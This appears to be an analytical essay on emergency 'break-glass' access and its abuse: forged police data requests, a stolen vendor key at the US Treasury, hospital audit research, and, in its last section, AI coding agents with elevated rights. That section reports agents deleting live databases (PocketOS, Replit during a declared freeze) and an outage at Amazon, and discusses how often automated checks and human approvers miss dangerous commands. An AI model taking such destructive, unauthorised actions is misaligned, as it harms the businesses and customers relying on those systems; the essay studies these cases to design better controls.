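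The Inspector General's first report made the practice public in March 2007, and the FBI banned the letters that month. It also trained its staff, moved the phone companies' employees out of its offices, and later deleted the records for nearly 20% of the numbers listed in the exigent and blanket letters. Prosecutors declined to charge anyone.

The FBI promised to send subpoenas later, but the promise had no deadline, and the FBI had no system for tracking which subpoenas it had yet to send. The phone companies could have pressed it to follow through by refusing new letters until the old subpoenas arrived, just as an organization might suspend an engineer's right to override until her last case is closed. Refusing new letters would probably have ended the practice quickly, though it might also have delayed records in a real emergency.

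### Forged police emergencies

Elsewhere, people use the emergency exception every day. American police normally need a warrant or subpoena to get a customer's data from a technology company. In an *emergency data request*, an officer instead attests that somebody will be hurt or killed unless the company provides the data quickly. According to the security news site Krebs on Security (2024), the officer needs no court documents, and the company can't easily tell right away whether the request is genuine. Malwarebytes' *Hackers fool major tech companies into handing over data of women* (2022) notes that companies usually have no legal duty to answer, but generally answer as a sign of good faith.

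The company relies on the officer's word and an email address instead of a court's approval, and a criminal can supply both. The FBI's *Easy Access to Information for Conducting Fraudulent Emergency Data Requests* (2024) warned that criminals were probably breaking into government email accounts and using them to send forged requests. Some of the forgeries included the claim that a person would "suffer greatly or die" if the company didn't answer at once. One criminal offered lessons for $100. Krebs on Security found another who charged $1,000 to $3,000 for each successful request and promised a refund if the company refused. These criminals' advertisements show that a market exists but are poor evidence of how often the forgeries work.

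Some cases are confirmed, however. In 2021 and 2022, hackers linked to a group called Lapsus$ obtained user data from companies including Apple, Meta and Discord (Martin, 2026, *Revolut handed customer data to fraudsters using government email account*). Malwarebytes describes criminals using data from forged requests to pressure women and children into making sexual images.

Martin writes mainly about a newer case. In September 2026 Revolut, a British financial technology company with more than 80 million customers, confirmed that it had given customer data to fraudsters who wrote from a real government agency's email domain. The data included copies of passports, selfies taken to prove identity, bank statements and Bitcoin transactions. Many of the victims seem to have been wealthy people in the cryptocurrency business.

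According to International Cyber Digest's *Revolut gave away customers' data* (2026), the request passed the technical checks on its origin. Those checks can confirm that an email came from the domain it names, but not that the sender is an official or that anybody is in danger. Revolut said that when it discovered the fraud, it blocked the address, alerted the agency, the police and regulators, and told the affected customers. It said only that their number was limited. A Telegram account claimed responsibility and posted what it said was the stolen data, and the perpetrators said they wanted Revolut to pay to keep the rest private.

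A forged police request can succeed without a stolen government account. 404 Media reported that Verizon, the American phone company, gave a victim's address and phone logs to an alleged stalker who posed as police and wrote from ProtonMail, an email service open to anyone. The man then drove, armed with a knife, to where he thought the victim lived.

### How many of the requests are forged?

Law enforcement sent Verizon more than 127,000 demands for customer data in the second half of 2023, according to company figures cited by Krebs on Security. More than 36,000 of them (28%) were emergency requests, or nearly 200 a day. Verizon provided records in response to about 90% of all demands.

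Kodex, which screens emergency requests for other firms, told Krebs on Security that it handled 1,597 of them over a year and that 485 (30%) failed a second round of verification.

If all 485 were forged, answering every request would do less harm on average only if giving data to a criminal did less than about 2.3 times the harm of refusing a real emergency. The bank's limit was 999 times. Even with the lower limit, a company might still answer every request, since the genuine ones may involve a kidnapping, but it would have to accept a lot of leaks.

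The 30% figure probably doesn't apply to other companies. A real officer can fail verification by filling in a form badly, and Kodex's customers may attract more forgeries than Verizon does. Some forgeries could also have passed verification.

It is better for companies to verify a request than to answer or refuse it on sight. The FBI advises them to look for doctored signatures and logos, to check that the laws cited belong to the right country, and to contact the sender and the authority if they have doubts. The company needs to call a phone number it found itself, because a thief who controls the sender's mailbox will confirm the request if the company replies by email. Many emergencies allow the few minutes a call takes, though a small police station may not answer at 3 a.m.

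PayPal refused one forged request that cited a child-trafficking investigation and included a case number and a legal code. It was made to look like a request under a mutual legal assistance treaty, a type that criminals often lump together with emergency requests.

Kodex, which 60 technology companies use to handle all the police requests they receive, scores officials by their record of valid requests. Kodex says it can stop a forgery sent to one customer from working on another. But the score measures the account's history, so a thief who hijacks a well-used account gets its good score. An honest officer making a first emergency request starts with a poor score. Criminals already advertise Kodex accounts for sale. Kodex's founder, Matt Donahue, described how an impostor might first ask a company to freeze an account, which reveals nothing and builds trust, and later ask for the money.

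The FBI's notice also recommends stronger logins and just-in-time access for administrators. Just-in-time access would do little here, because the stolen account is usually an ordinary mailbox. Nobody in the police force would list it as privileged, since it has no special rights there, but an email from it can obtain customer records from dozens of companies.

Bruce Schneier has long argued that if a technical bypass of encryption is built for the police, criminals will use it too. *Criminals Exploiting FBI Emergency Data Requests* extends his argument to non-technical bypasses. The forged requests support that prediction, but they don't settle whether the police should lose the bypass. According to Malwarebytes, Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, told Bloomberg that emergency data requests are used in real life-threatening emergencies every day.

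### A stolen key at the US Treasury

In December 2024, intruders reached computers at the US Treasury with a key they had stolen from BeyondTrust, a company that sells software for controlling privileged access. They did not claim any emergency. The Treasury used BeyondTrust's Remote Support product, which lets a technician operate somebody's computer from elsewhere, to help staff in its central offices.

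The usual rule for such a tool is that a technician logs in before touching anybody's machine. BeyondTrust also held an API key, a secret that one program uses to identify itself to another, which could act on the service from behind the login page. The Hacker News' *BeyondTrust Zero-Day Breach* (2025) sets out the company's account of what happened:

1. The intruders used a previously unknown flaw in another company's software to get into a system in one of BeyondTrust's cloud accounts.
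2. From there they obtained the API key.
3. The key worked on a separate cloud account, which ran Remote Support for customers.
4. They used it to reset passwords within the product, and so got into the systems of 17 customers.

The U.S. Treasury Department (2024) told the Senate's banking committee that the intruders had overridden the service's security, entered some Treasury staff workstations and opened unclassified documents. It attributed the attack to hackers backed by the Chinese state. CPA Practice Advisor's *Chinese Hackers Accessed Yellen’s Computer in Treasury Breach* (2025), citing an internal Treasury report seen by Bloomberg, says the intruders got into more than 400 computers, including that of then Treasury Secretary Janet Yellen, and opened more than 3,000 files. They also obtained staff usernames and passwords, but did not reach the department's email or classified systems.

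BeyondTrust first noticed odd activity at one customer on 2 December, and three days later it found that others were affected and revoked the key, according to Cybersecurity Dive. The Treasury learned of the intrusion from BeyondTrust on 8 December, though it said its own detailed logs helped the response afterwards.

BeyondTrust suspended the affected customers' systems, gave them replacements and fixed two flaws in its products. The Treasury's compromised service went offline. In January 2025 the government imposed sanctions on Yin Kecheng, a Shanghai-based hacker. The U.S. Treasury Department's *Treasury Sanctions Company Associated with Salt Typhoon* (2025) links him to the intrusion. Prosecutors later unsealed an indictment against him.

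GovExec's *Lawmakers request briefing from Treasury secretary on Chinese hack* (2025) noted that the tool was not listed in the FedRAMP marketplace. A listing would have meant more scrutiny, but it is unclear whether that would have protected a key that the intruders reached through a third company's software.

Remote-access products have remained a target. SecurityWeek's *BeyondTrust Vulnerability Exploited in Ransomware Attacks* describes a flaw disclosed in February 2026 that let attackers run commands on BeyondTrust's Remote Support and Privileged Remote Access products without logging in. Attacks began within 24 hours of someone publishing a working exploit, and criminals later used the flaw in ransomware attacks.

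The Treasury case shows that the earlier count of the bank's privileged hours was incomplete, because it covered only people's accounts. The system that grants just-in-time access must be able to grant it at any moment, so it has standing privilege itself. Someone who steals that system's key doesn't have to request a role or wait for approval, and has no time limit.

The bank should treat the system's key as one of its most dangerous credentials, keep it away from anything that faces the internet, and replace it often. It should also have its servers record who connects to them, so that the bank doesn't depend on the supplier to notice an intruder.

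### Matching the check to the failure

| What went wrong | Example | A check aimed at it |
|---|---|---|
| False claim of emergency | Many of the exigent letters | Somebody outside the unit confirms the emergency |
| False identity | The requests to Revolut | A call to a number the company found for itself |
| Stolen tool | The BeyondTrust key | Keys that expire soon and reach few machines |
| True emergency, used for more than it required | Urgent record requests with no date range | A request must name the records and dates it covers |

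Some abuses fit two categories. A forged police request has a false sender and usually a false emergency, and a company can stop it by disproving either. The sender is normally easier to check, since a company in California can phone a police force in Italy but can't readily find out whether a child there is missing. Checking identity would not have stopped the exigent letters, because real FBI employees signed all of them on official letterhead.

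The FBI staff were insiders working for their employer, but an insider can also use an override for private reasons. Suppose that during a real outage the bank's engineer signs in to the emergency account (SAP, the business software company, calls its version a "firefighter" account), repairs the database, and then looks up her former husband's payments. Her identity and the emergency are both genuine, and everybody expects the alarm that goes off, so only a record of what she opened would reveal the abuse. A reviewer would still have to notice one customer's payments among all the commands she ran that night. Limiting her to a narrow repair operation that can't open customers' payments would prevent the abuse.

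Without the outage, the engineer would have had to invent an emergency, and the reviewer could have caught her by checking whether the database was down.

### The abuse nobody hears about

The known cases are a skewed sample because they include only abuse that someone detected. One FBI supervisor in New York estimated that he had signed at least 50 to 60 exigent letters, but the Inspector General found only 19 of them. Across the FBI, the Inspector General identified 798 letters and believed there had been more, but couldn't determine how many because the FBI's records were so poor. The Inspector General also couldn't reliably count sneak peeks.

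Publicly known cases probably also overstate the share of forged requests that come from extortionists. The people who deceived Revolut advertised the theft because they wanted a ransom. A stalker or foreign spy who got the same data would have good reason to keep quiet, and the company might still believe it had helped the police.

Good uses are hard to count as well. If a phone company's records help the police find a kidnapped child, its transparency report shows one more emergency request, just as it would for a successful forgery. Of the requests Kodex handled, 1,112 did not fail its second check. Nobody has published how many of those helped somebody in danger or how many were undetected forgeries.

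## Does after-the-fact review catch or deter misuse?

Break-glass access relies on someone reviewing each use afterwards. Australia's privacy regulator, the OAIC, checked whether this happens with the emergency button in My Health Record. *My Health Record Emergency Access* describes its survey of 150 general practices and 150 retail pharmacies. According to the system operator's logs, all 300 had used the button at least once in 2022, so the OAIC could compare what each organisation believed with what its staff had done.

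Of the 300, 272 (91%) responded. When OAIC asked how often staff had used the button that year, 145 of the 222 that answered (65%) said never. Only 37 gave the right number. Of the respondents, 28% said they record each use, and fewer than 13% said they review access logs. When OAIC compared the records organisations did keep with the agency's logs, all but one set appeared incomplete.

Written policies didn't help much. Of the 89 respondents whose policies covered keeping such records, almost half didn't keep them.

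These organisations may not be typical, because OAIC chose them partly based on how heavily they used the system. The person who filled in the form may also not have known everything their colleagues did, but most of the organisations had seven or fewer people with access to My Health Record, so it would have been easy to ask. OAIC didn't request supporting documents, so the figures for recording and reviewing are self-reported.

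Almost all respondents said they had never identified any misuse. That isn't very reassuring, since most didn't know anyone had pressed the button. The survey prompted some respondents to review their uses, including some that may have been improper.

The agency that runs the system can still ask a clinic to explain a use, but if the clinic kept no record, the agency has little to check the answer against.

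### How many reviewers would it take?

A small clinic could review its overrides in a few minutes a month, but review takes far longer at a hospital where overriding is routine. At the eight Norwegian hospitals with 54,096 overrides in a month, spending two minutes on each would take about 1,800 hours, the work of about eleven full-time reviewers at 160 hours a month each. At the same rate, one person could review the 67 emergency accesses in a little over two hours.

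The figure of eleven reviewers for eight hospitals is based on two minutes per review, which is only enough time to read the log entry and the reason the employee picked from a menu. To find out whether a secretary really had a letter to finish, the reviewer has to open the record or phone the ward. If each review took 15 minutes, the hospitals would need about 85 reviewers.

Reviewing all record access, not just the overrides, would take much more work. Staff at Rikshospitalet in Oslo opened records more than a million times in October 2010, according to Hystad, and spending two minutes reviewing each access would keep about 200 people busy. Norwegian hospitals therefore often checked only the exception logs, so anyone who snooped through ordinary access was unlikely to be caught by these reviews.

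Reviewers who can check only a sample will miss most of the misuse, but they may still be able to make the expected penalty for misuse outweigh the expected gain.

### Making misuse a bad bet

*Audit Games* (Blocki, Christin and colleagues, 2013) models this as a game between a defender, such as a hospital, and an adversary, such as a nosy employee. The defender chooses how likely it is to inspect each kind of access and how severely to punish misuse. The model lets the adversary see both choices because security shouldn't depend on keeping them secret. The adversary then does whatever benefits it most.

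Suppose misuse is worth *g* to the employee, the hospital inspects a share *p* of uses, and the penalty is worth *P*. If the employee keeps the gain even when caught, as someone who has read a neighbour's diagnosis does, the misuse is worth *g* − *pP* on average. It stops paying once *P* reaches *g*/*p*. If misuse is worth 100 and the hospital inspects 2% of uses, the penalty must be worth at least 100/0.02 = 5,000. (If the hospital can take the gain away, 4,900 is enough.)

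More inspection allows a milder penalty. For a bank with 100 overrides a week and 15 minutes for each review, the choices look like this:

| Share inspected | Reviewing time a week | Penalty needed if misuse is worth 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 30 minutes | 5,000 |
| 10% | 2.5 hours | 1,000 |
| 50% | 12.5 hours | 200 |
| 100% | 25 hours | 100 |

In Blocki and colleagues' model, the defender takes a loss that rises with the penalty, whether or not it catches anybody, because people work less well when they fear heavy fines. Without that loss, the best policy on these numbers would seem to be to inspect almost nothing and threaten ruinous penalties. The best policy in the model balances the loss against the value of the extra deterrence.

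The defender also has to divide its inspections between targets. If a celebrity's record is worth 400 to a snoop and an ordinary one 100, then with a penalty of 5,000 the hospital must inspect 8% of the celebrity openings and 2% of the others. The best policy is hard to compute because the penalty and the inspection chances are multiplied together. The paper's main result is an algorithm that, in a reasonable time, gets as close to the best policy as the defender wants.

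Sampling is a much better defence against nosiness than against well-paid theft. If reviewers inspect 2% of accesses, the penalty has to be worth at least 50 times what the employee gains from misuse. For an employee who would pay £100 to satisfy their curiosity, that is £5,000, much less than most people would lose by being fired, so the inspections ought to deter them. But if somebody offers the employee £100,000 for the customer list, the penalty has to be worth £5 million. No employer can take that from a member of staff, though the prospect of prison might be enough to deter some people.

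The sum also assumes that an inspector always recognises misuse. If inspectors recognise it half the time, the penalty has to double to 10,000.

A bigger problem is that employees have to guess *p*, and a pharmacist in the Australian survey could reasonably have guessed zero. Similarly, in 2008 Norway's health inspectorate listed the low risk of being caught and punished among six causes of poor access control at the hospital trust in Bergen.

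Logging evidently doesn't deter everyone from snooping in patient records. The two Norwegian surveys that found staff with too little or too much access also asked about this. In the first, by Andresen and Aasland, 17.6% said they had read patient information at least once without a good professional or ethical reason. In the second, at Oslo University Hospital, 13.6% said they had read confidential patient information without a professional reason.

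### Warning people at the moment of access

A hospital can deter more misuse with the same number of inspections by warning some users before they open a record. *To Warn or Not to Warn* (Yan, Xu and colleagues, 2019) adds this warning to the game. When somebody makes a suspicious request, the system can show a message that the access may be investigated and ask whether to proceed. The auditor later chooses which accesses to investigate.

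In the payoffs Yan and colleagues use for a patient who shares the employee's surname, a snoop gains 400 if nobody audits the access and loses 2,000 if somebody does. If the hospital can audit 10% of such requests and gives no warnings, the average payoff from snooping is 0.9 × 400 − 0.1 × 2,000 = 160, so a rational snoop goes ahead every time.

Now suppose the hospital shows the warning on a random 60% of these requests and uses all its audits on them. One in six warned requests then gets an audit. The snoop's expected gain from going ahead after a warning is (5/6) × 400 − (1/6) × 2,000 = 0, so in the model the snoop gives up. The hospital stops 60% of the snooping without doing any extra audits.

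The other 40% goes through with no warning and no chance of an audit. The snoop's average gain is still 0.4 × 400 = 160, as before. But abandoned attempts do the hospital no harm, so on the paper's payoffs its average loss falls from 350 to 160, before counting the cost of the warnings.

An obvious counter-strategy is to back out whenever a warning appears and try again until none does. Yan and colleagues answer that backing out identifies the person. They hold back 1% or 5% of the audit budget for people who retreat and come back. (An honest doctor who hesitates and then returns would look the same.)

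Yan and colleagues tested the scheme on access logs from Vanderbilt, the Nashville hospital in the medicine-cabinet case. The logs cover 10.75 million accesses on 56 working days in 2017. Software raised about 460 alerts a day, using seven combinations of signs such as a shared surname, a shared address, the same department, or homes within half a mile of each other. The researchers assumed that the hospital could audit 30, 50 or 70 alerts a day.

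Warnings improved the auditor's expected payoff by 16% at 30 audits a day and 77% at 70 when the penalty for scaring off an honest user was lowest. At the highest penalty, the improvement was about 3% with 30 audits, the least favourable setting, but stayed above 60% with 70. In these tests, the number of audits mattered more than the size of the penalty.

The evaluation used real logs and alerts but hypothetical attackers. The model assumes one perfectly rational attacker per day, with payoffs set with help from a domain expert. The 77% is an improvement in a computed score, and nobody counted actual breaches. Chen, Hu and Jiang (2022), in *Strategic Signaling for Utility Control in Audit Games*, object that a real auditor doesn't know an attacker's strategy. They propose a policy meant to control the attacker's gain whatever the strategy is, but they tested it only in simulations.

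### An email the same night

Some evidence also comes from real employees. In *Effectiveness of Email Warning on Reducing Hospital Employees' Unauthorized Access*, Jiang, Culbertson and Bai (2022) studied a large academic medical centre whose monitoring system flagged 444 employees between January and July 2018 for opening records without a known work reason. The hospital emailed 219 of them about the access on the night they were flagged and sent nothing to the other 225.

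HealthITSecurity's *Employee Email Warnings Reduce EHR Snooping, Unauthorized PHI Access* reports that four of the employees who were emailed a warning after accessing patient information without authorization (about 2%) did so again, compared with 90 (40%) of those who weren't emailed.

This is the best evidence here that review can deter misuse. Both groups presumably knew that the hospital logged their accesses, but 40% of the unwarned group repeated theirs. Learning that somebody had read the log seems to have changed people's behaviour.

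The result calls for caution because Culbertson was chief executive of a company that sells this kind of monitoring, as Protenus' *JAMA Open Network Article* shows. Accounts also differ on whether the trial was randomised. Veeva's *The Effectiveness of Email Alerting on Reducing Employees Unauthorized Access* says it was, but the paper's own title calls it nonrandomised. If the hospital didn't assign employees at random, the two groups may have differed from the start, although only a very large difference would explain 2% against 40%.

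The trial, at one hospital, measured repeat offences among people the software had already flagged. It can't show whether the emails deterred anyone from a first offence, or whether some people switched to a colleague's login.

Still, the bank could easily send an email the same night after every override, and reading it would be only a small inconvenience for an engineer who had a good reason.

### Finding misuse in the log

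A warning or an audit does no good if the software flags the wrong accesses. Some misuse is easy to spot. CMS, the US Medicare and Medicaid agency, describes a case in which someone used one emergency-room employee's login to view summaries of more than 763,000 patients between late 2009 and July 2011. An employee in the same job would normally have viewed about 12,100 over that period. A count would have shown that this login was about 60 times as active as the others, but the viewing went on for more than eighteen months. The hospital and the FBI eventually used the log to identify the culprit.

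Someone who looks up one neighbour is much harder to find. Many hospitals use preset rules to flag accesses as high-risk, for example when the patient is the employee's relative or co-worker. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Auditing Rules for Electronic Health Record Systems* (Hedda et al., 2018) tested such rules on 8 million accesses from one week. Some flags came up more often than theory predicted, which could mean that staff were seeking those patients out, or that people tend to get treated where they and their families work.

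Hedda and colleagues then looked for innocent explanations, and five simple reasons accounted for between 16% and 43% of the accesses. The rest weren't necessarily improper, because care can require access for many other reasons. If the same five reasons explained the same share of Vanderbilt's 460 daily alerts, a person would still have to check between 260 and 390, several times the 30 to 70 audits that Yan and colleagues allowed for.

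Oslo University Hospital tried a statistical method instead. *Mønstergjenkjenningsprosjektet ved Oslo universitetssykehus*, by the hospital's privacy adviser, Grimnes, describes how poorly the existing methods worked. Random checks had an extremely low hit rate, and complaints from patients who had seen their own logs rarely produced results. Checks on the records of famous people did turn up misuse, but they did nothing for the average patient.

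The random checks were unlikely to catch misuse. If one opening in 10,000 is improper, a reviewer who checks 150 at random has about a 1.5% chance of seeing an improper one.

In the pilot, software scored each of about 7.3 million record openings from the second half of 2011. An opening scored higher if the patient was a colleague, if it fell outside the patient's period of treatment, or if the employee's department rarely dealt with the patient's department. It scored lower if the employee then wrote something in the record. The software learned what was normal from the hospital's own data. A fixed rule might flag a geriatrician for opening a child's record, but the software would give that opening a low score if geriatricians at the hospital often helped with such cases.

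Hystad says about 150 openings scored especially high. The project team showed 33 to the heads of clinics, who followed up on 29. Grimnes cautions that not all 29 were unauthorised, but says the findings gave grounds for a written warning.

The software cut 7.3 million openings down to a list that one person could read in a day or two, and the clinic heads thought nearly all the cases that reached them were worth pursuing. That is much better than relying on luck, but it doesn't show how much misuse the software missed, and there are signs that it missed a lot. If 13.6% of the hospital's roughly 20,000 employees had read records without a professional reason, as in the survey, that would be about 2,700 people. 29 is far fewer, although the comparison is rough because the survey didn't sample the whole staff and wasn't limited to six months.

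The method also treats common behaviour as probably legitimate, which is a weakness when reviewing break-glass access. If staff across a whole ward get into the habit of looking up their neighbours, each look-up seems more normal. Software of this kind is therefore bad at finding misuse that has become routine, although it is good at finding unusual behaviour.

The pilot led to plans for a national method, which had begun by September 2013. But in 2014, Hystad concluded that nobody was systematically following up the long logs that frequent overrides produce.

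### Staff who stop looking

Logging can also deter legitimate work. In Andresen and Aasland's survey, 5.1% of respondents (about 20 people) said that at least once they hadn't read information they should have read, because the system could trace the access to them. In the Oslo survey, 14.7% (about 39 people) agreed at least slightly that the thought of the log had stopped them from reading something they should have read for professional reasons.

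The two figures aren't directly comparable, because one survey asked about an event and the other about agreement with a statement. Neither survey measured whether patients were harmed. But a doctor who doesn't open a record may miss an allergy, and a reviewer can't find that in the log because an unopened record leaves no entry.

Similarly, 18.6% of Vanderbilt users who saw a warning backed out. Yan and colleagues treat them as honest users scared off by the message, reasoning that real attacks are extremely rare, though some may have been snoops who changed their minds. A hospital that counts every abandoned access as a success will overestimate the warning's effectiveness, and a bank will make the same mistake if it counts every drop in its engineers' overrides as a success.

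Weak protection can also harm medical care. In a 2008 Norwegian survey, 17% of respondents had no trust at all that hospital staff would look at personal information only with good reason. Hystad notes that patients who fear misuse may keep things from their doctors. A hospital can therefore lose clinical information by watching its staff too closely or too little, and nobody has measured which loss is larger.

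Hospitals can probably reduce the first loss while keeping the log. The email in the Jiang trial went only to people the software had already flagged, whereas a warning screen can interrupt anyone. It would also help to tell staff what happens in a review, and that reviewers don't punish people for opening a record in good faith.

### When review can replace approval

The bank must decide which actions an engineer may take at 3 a.m. if someone reviews them in the morning, and four conditions matter to that decision.

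The bank must be able to tell who acted, because punishment deters nobody if it falls on the wrong person. In the CMS case, the log at first showed only a login. It is easier to identify who acted when an engineer uses an override under their own name than when they use a shared emergency account.

The harm must be something the bank can undo or punish. If it can undo the harm, a late review is still worth having. If it can't, the review has to work by deterrence, which means that the penalty must outweigh the gain and the bank must be able to reach the person. A thief in another country fails that test. (So may an AI agent, which has no job to lose.)

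There must be enough reviewers for the number of overrides, and staff must know that overrides are reviewed. A bank with two overrides a month can review them all. One with hundreds a week can review a sample, but only for actions where the gain from misuse is small. For the rest, it should first reduce the number of overrides by building safe operations for the common tasks.

Finally, the person under review must not be able to change the log. The calculations above all assume that an inspector who looks will see what happened. Someone who can delete entries can bring *p* down to nearly zero, and then no penalty is large enough to deter them.

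Changing a database setting can meet all four conditions. Reading customers' payments easily meets three, but nobody can undo it, so the bank has to rely on deterrence and would do better to leave that access out of the repair role. Sending a large sum abroad fails the second condition, since the money may be gone by morning and a thief with a stolen login may never be found. The bank should require a second person's approval for such transfers even in an emergency, and have enough approvers that one can be reached.

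## What changes when an AI agent uses elevated access?

Suppose the bank assigns its 3 a.m. repairs to an AI agent, an AI system that can use tools to act, for example by running commands. The agent can start within seconds at any hour, so nobody has to wake the engineer. The bank still has to decide which rights the agent gets and who, if anybody, approves its actions.

### Where an agent's rights come from

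An agent often uses the rights of the person who started it. Amazon employees told the Financial Times in February 2026 that the company treated its AI tools as an extension of the operator and gave them the same permissions. If the bank did this, an agent that the engineer started on Tuesday evening could use her two-hour grant, and the log would show both her commands and the agent's under her name.

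Other agents present a token. Abdelwahab explains in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that Railway, a company that hosts its customers' software and databases, offers tokens for a whole account, a workspace or a single project. A long-lived token of this kind gives standing privilege to any program that holds it. Railway also has a connection for agents. The user signs in through a browser and chooses which projects the agent may reach, and the agent then gets a short-lived token and a fixed set of tools. This combines just-in-time access with narrow operations.

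Some agents also ask before they act. In manual mode, Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, prompts the user before it runs a command or changes a file. Users can write rules that allow or forbid particular actions. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code enforces these rules, whereas instructions to the model only influence what it tries to do.

Claude Code users can also turn on a bypass mode, in which the agent acts without asking for permission, except for a few actions that no mode approves automatically. This works like an override that stays open for the whole session, without requiring a reason or setting off an alarm.

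A newer setting, auto mode, replaces the human approver with a second AI model. It became the default for new sessions on Anthropic's individual and team plans in August 2026. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the agent can read files and edit those inside its project without a check, partly because users can review the edits in the project's history. The second model checks most other actions before they run. If it refuses three actions in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

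### How carefully do people approve?

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts. Most of the commands are probably safe, so the high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness. But users reject 39% of the plans the agent shows them for a whole piece of work. Some of those rejections must be about taste rather than danger, but users evidently do read the plans.

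Anthropic also ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers who knew only that they were taking part in a coding study. Partway through each session, it replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. 143 testers (13.6%) refused it, while the automatic check blocked 937 of the same commands (89%).

The testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in the session, but about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Fatigue can explain only part of the problem, since they missed more than four in five even when they were fresh.

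These testers weren't working on their own projects and had nothing to lose, and Anthropic was testing its own product. An engineer in charge of a live payments database would probably check more carefully. Still, the result suggests that a bank would struggle to fix weak approval by adding approvers. If two people each catch 13.6% of dangerous commands and their misses are independent, together they would catch only about 25% (1 − 0.864²).

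Adding a person to the automatic check would have helped even less. The testers refused only 6 of the 116 commands that the check let through, so the two together would have stopped 943 commands, or 89.6%, compared with 89.0% for the check alone.

In a weblog post about these figures, Willison accepted that constant prompts don't make people safe but pointed out that 11% of the dangerous commands still got past the check. The check did somewhat worse on a small set of real cases, missing 17% of 52 actions in which an agent had gone beyond what an Anthropic employee wanted. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check detected the danger but wrongly classified the action as approved by the user. For example, a request to tidy up some work doesn't obviously authorise deleting its history.

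Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves, but a stream of prompts is a poor way to do that, according to its own evidence. The bank would probably do better to show an engineer one plan for the whole repair.

### What experienced users do

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that people with fewer than 50 Claude Code sessions let it run without any manual approval in about 20% of them. By 750 sessions, the share is over 40%. Part of the rise may come from people gradually changing a default they never liked, and people who reach 750 sessions may have been more trusting to begin with.

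Experienced users also interrupt the agent more often than new users do, in about 9% of turns (the work between one user message and the next) compared with 5%. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to watching and stepping in. That may be right, but watching only works if the harm happens slowly enough for somebody to stop it.

By the summer, 25% of interactive sessions started in bypass mode, and 62% of users had used that mode or told Claude Code to stop asking about shell commands.

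The 97% approval rate isn't comparable to the 17% of record accesses that used an exception at the eight Norwegian hospitals. A doctor who overrides a refusal is requesting access herself and knows why she wants the record, while Claude Code users are approving a command they didn't write and may not understand. Approval is also the right answer to a harmless prompt, whereas hospitals intended overrides to be exceptions. A closer hospital equivalent would be the share of override requests that a supervisor approved, but in those hospitals no supervisor had to approve them. Claude Code users may well develop a habit similar to that of the hospitals' heavy override users, who said you get used to it.

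### A deleted database

PocketOS makes booking software for car rental firms. On 24 April 2026, a coding agent hit a credential problem during a routine task in the company's test environment. It tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, using a token that somebody had made for another job. The volume turned out to hold the live database, and the deletion took nine seconds. *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* (Crane) gives the founder's account.

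Railway's service required no confirmation before deleting the volume, and the backups were deleted with it. The newest copy PocketOS could restore was three months old. On Saturday morning, customers arrived to pick up cars, but the rental firms had no record of who they were. Crane spent the day helping the firms rebuild bookings from payment records, calendars and emails.

Abdelwahab, giving Railway's side, writes that the token covered the whole account and had no short time limit, and that the service treated the agent's request like one from any script. Crane wrote that Railway's tokens couldn't be limited to particular operations or environments. Abdelwahab replies that narrower tokens existed but admits that it wasn't obvious which kind to pick when creating one. Railway later recovered all the data.

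Railway already kept volumes deleted through its website for 48 hours so customers could recover them. Deletions through its API had no such delay until Railway (2026) added one. This delay is the closest equivalent in this case to Povey's compensating action, and it would have limited the incident to a brief outage.

### Amazon's disputed outage

In December 2025, engineers at Amazon's cloud business let its Kiro coding tool make changes to a live system. The tool chose to "delete and recreate the environment", according to four people who spoke to the Financial Times, and the service was down for 13 hours. The engineers hadn't needed a second person's approval, although such changes normally require it.

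Amazon disputes the cause. It says that a misconfigured role was at fault, that the same trouble could have occurred with any tool or without one, and that the event affected one cost-reporting service in one of its 39 regions. It told the newspaper that the engineer had broader permissions than expected. It also denied the newspaper's claim that a second event had affected its cloud business.

The two explanations are compatible. A role with too many rights is dangerous whoever uses it, and an agent may be more likely than a person to use the extra rights, though one case can't show whether it is. Amazon blames the configuration, but it responded by requiring peer review for access to live systems, so it accepts that a second approver was worth adding.

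### Would the usual controls have helped?

Two other cases involved people who were watching the agent. In Rootly's interview *Hey Claude, where's my database?*, course organiser Alexey Grigorev describes deleting his own live database with an agent's help in 2026. He had switched the prompts off and hadn't noticed that the agent had unpacked a file describing his live systems into its working folder. When the agent suggested deleting everything the file listed in one go, he agreed. Amazon had kept a hidden backup and took about a day to restore it.

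In July 2025, an agent from the software company Replit wiped a live database belonging to the investor Jason Lemkin during what Fortune (2025) describes as a "code and action freeze". Lemkin had told it to make no more changes without permission. But the freeze was an instruction to the model, and it evidently didn't remove the agent's write access to the database.

| Case | Rights the agent had | Time limit | Second approver |
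|---|---|---|---|
| PocketOS | A token for the whole hosting account | Would have helped if the token had expired after the job it was made for | Would probably have stopped it, if Railway had waited for a person to confirm |
| Amazon | The engineer's role, which was broader than expected | Unlikely to help, since the engineer had put the tool to work at the time | Might well have stopped it |
| Grigorev | Control of both his new and his live systems | No help, since he was present and working | Uncertain, since he approved the deletion himself without knowing what it covered |
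| Replit | Write access to live data | Would have helped if the access had ended when the freeze began | Would have helped if the software had enforced it |

The last column assumes that the approver is paying attention, which the testers' results make doubtful. Separating the agent from live data would have worked in all four cases, even if nobody was paying attention. Grigorev reached the same conclusion about his own case, though he decided fully separate systems were too much work for one person.

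### Two hours is a long time for an agent

The earlier count of privileged hours measures risk by the hour, which is reasonable for people because they work at roughly similar speeds. At one command a minute, the engineer can run 120 commands in a two-hour grant, while an agent that runs one a second can run 7,200. To limit the agent to 120 commands, the bank would have to cut the grant to two minutes, which is still thirteen times as long as the PocketOS deletion took.

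The bank would do better to limit how much an agent can change during a grant. For example, it could let the agent restart one database and require a new approval for a second. Such a limit would also catch some large mistakes. Anthropic describes one of its agents trying to stop processes across about two thousand groups of running programs and queuing deletions that would have shut down hundreds of processors during training jobs. An automatic check flagged the commands before they ran.

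An agent's speed also makes alarms less effective. An alarm based on an hourly search of the log may still interrupt a person, but it won't interrupt a deletion that takes nine seconds. The bank therefore needs either to check an agent's action beforehand or to delay the point at which it becomes final.

### Reasons cost nothing to write

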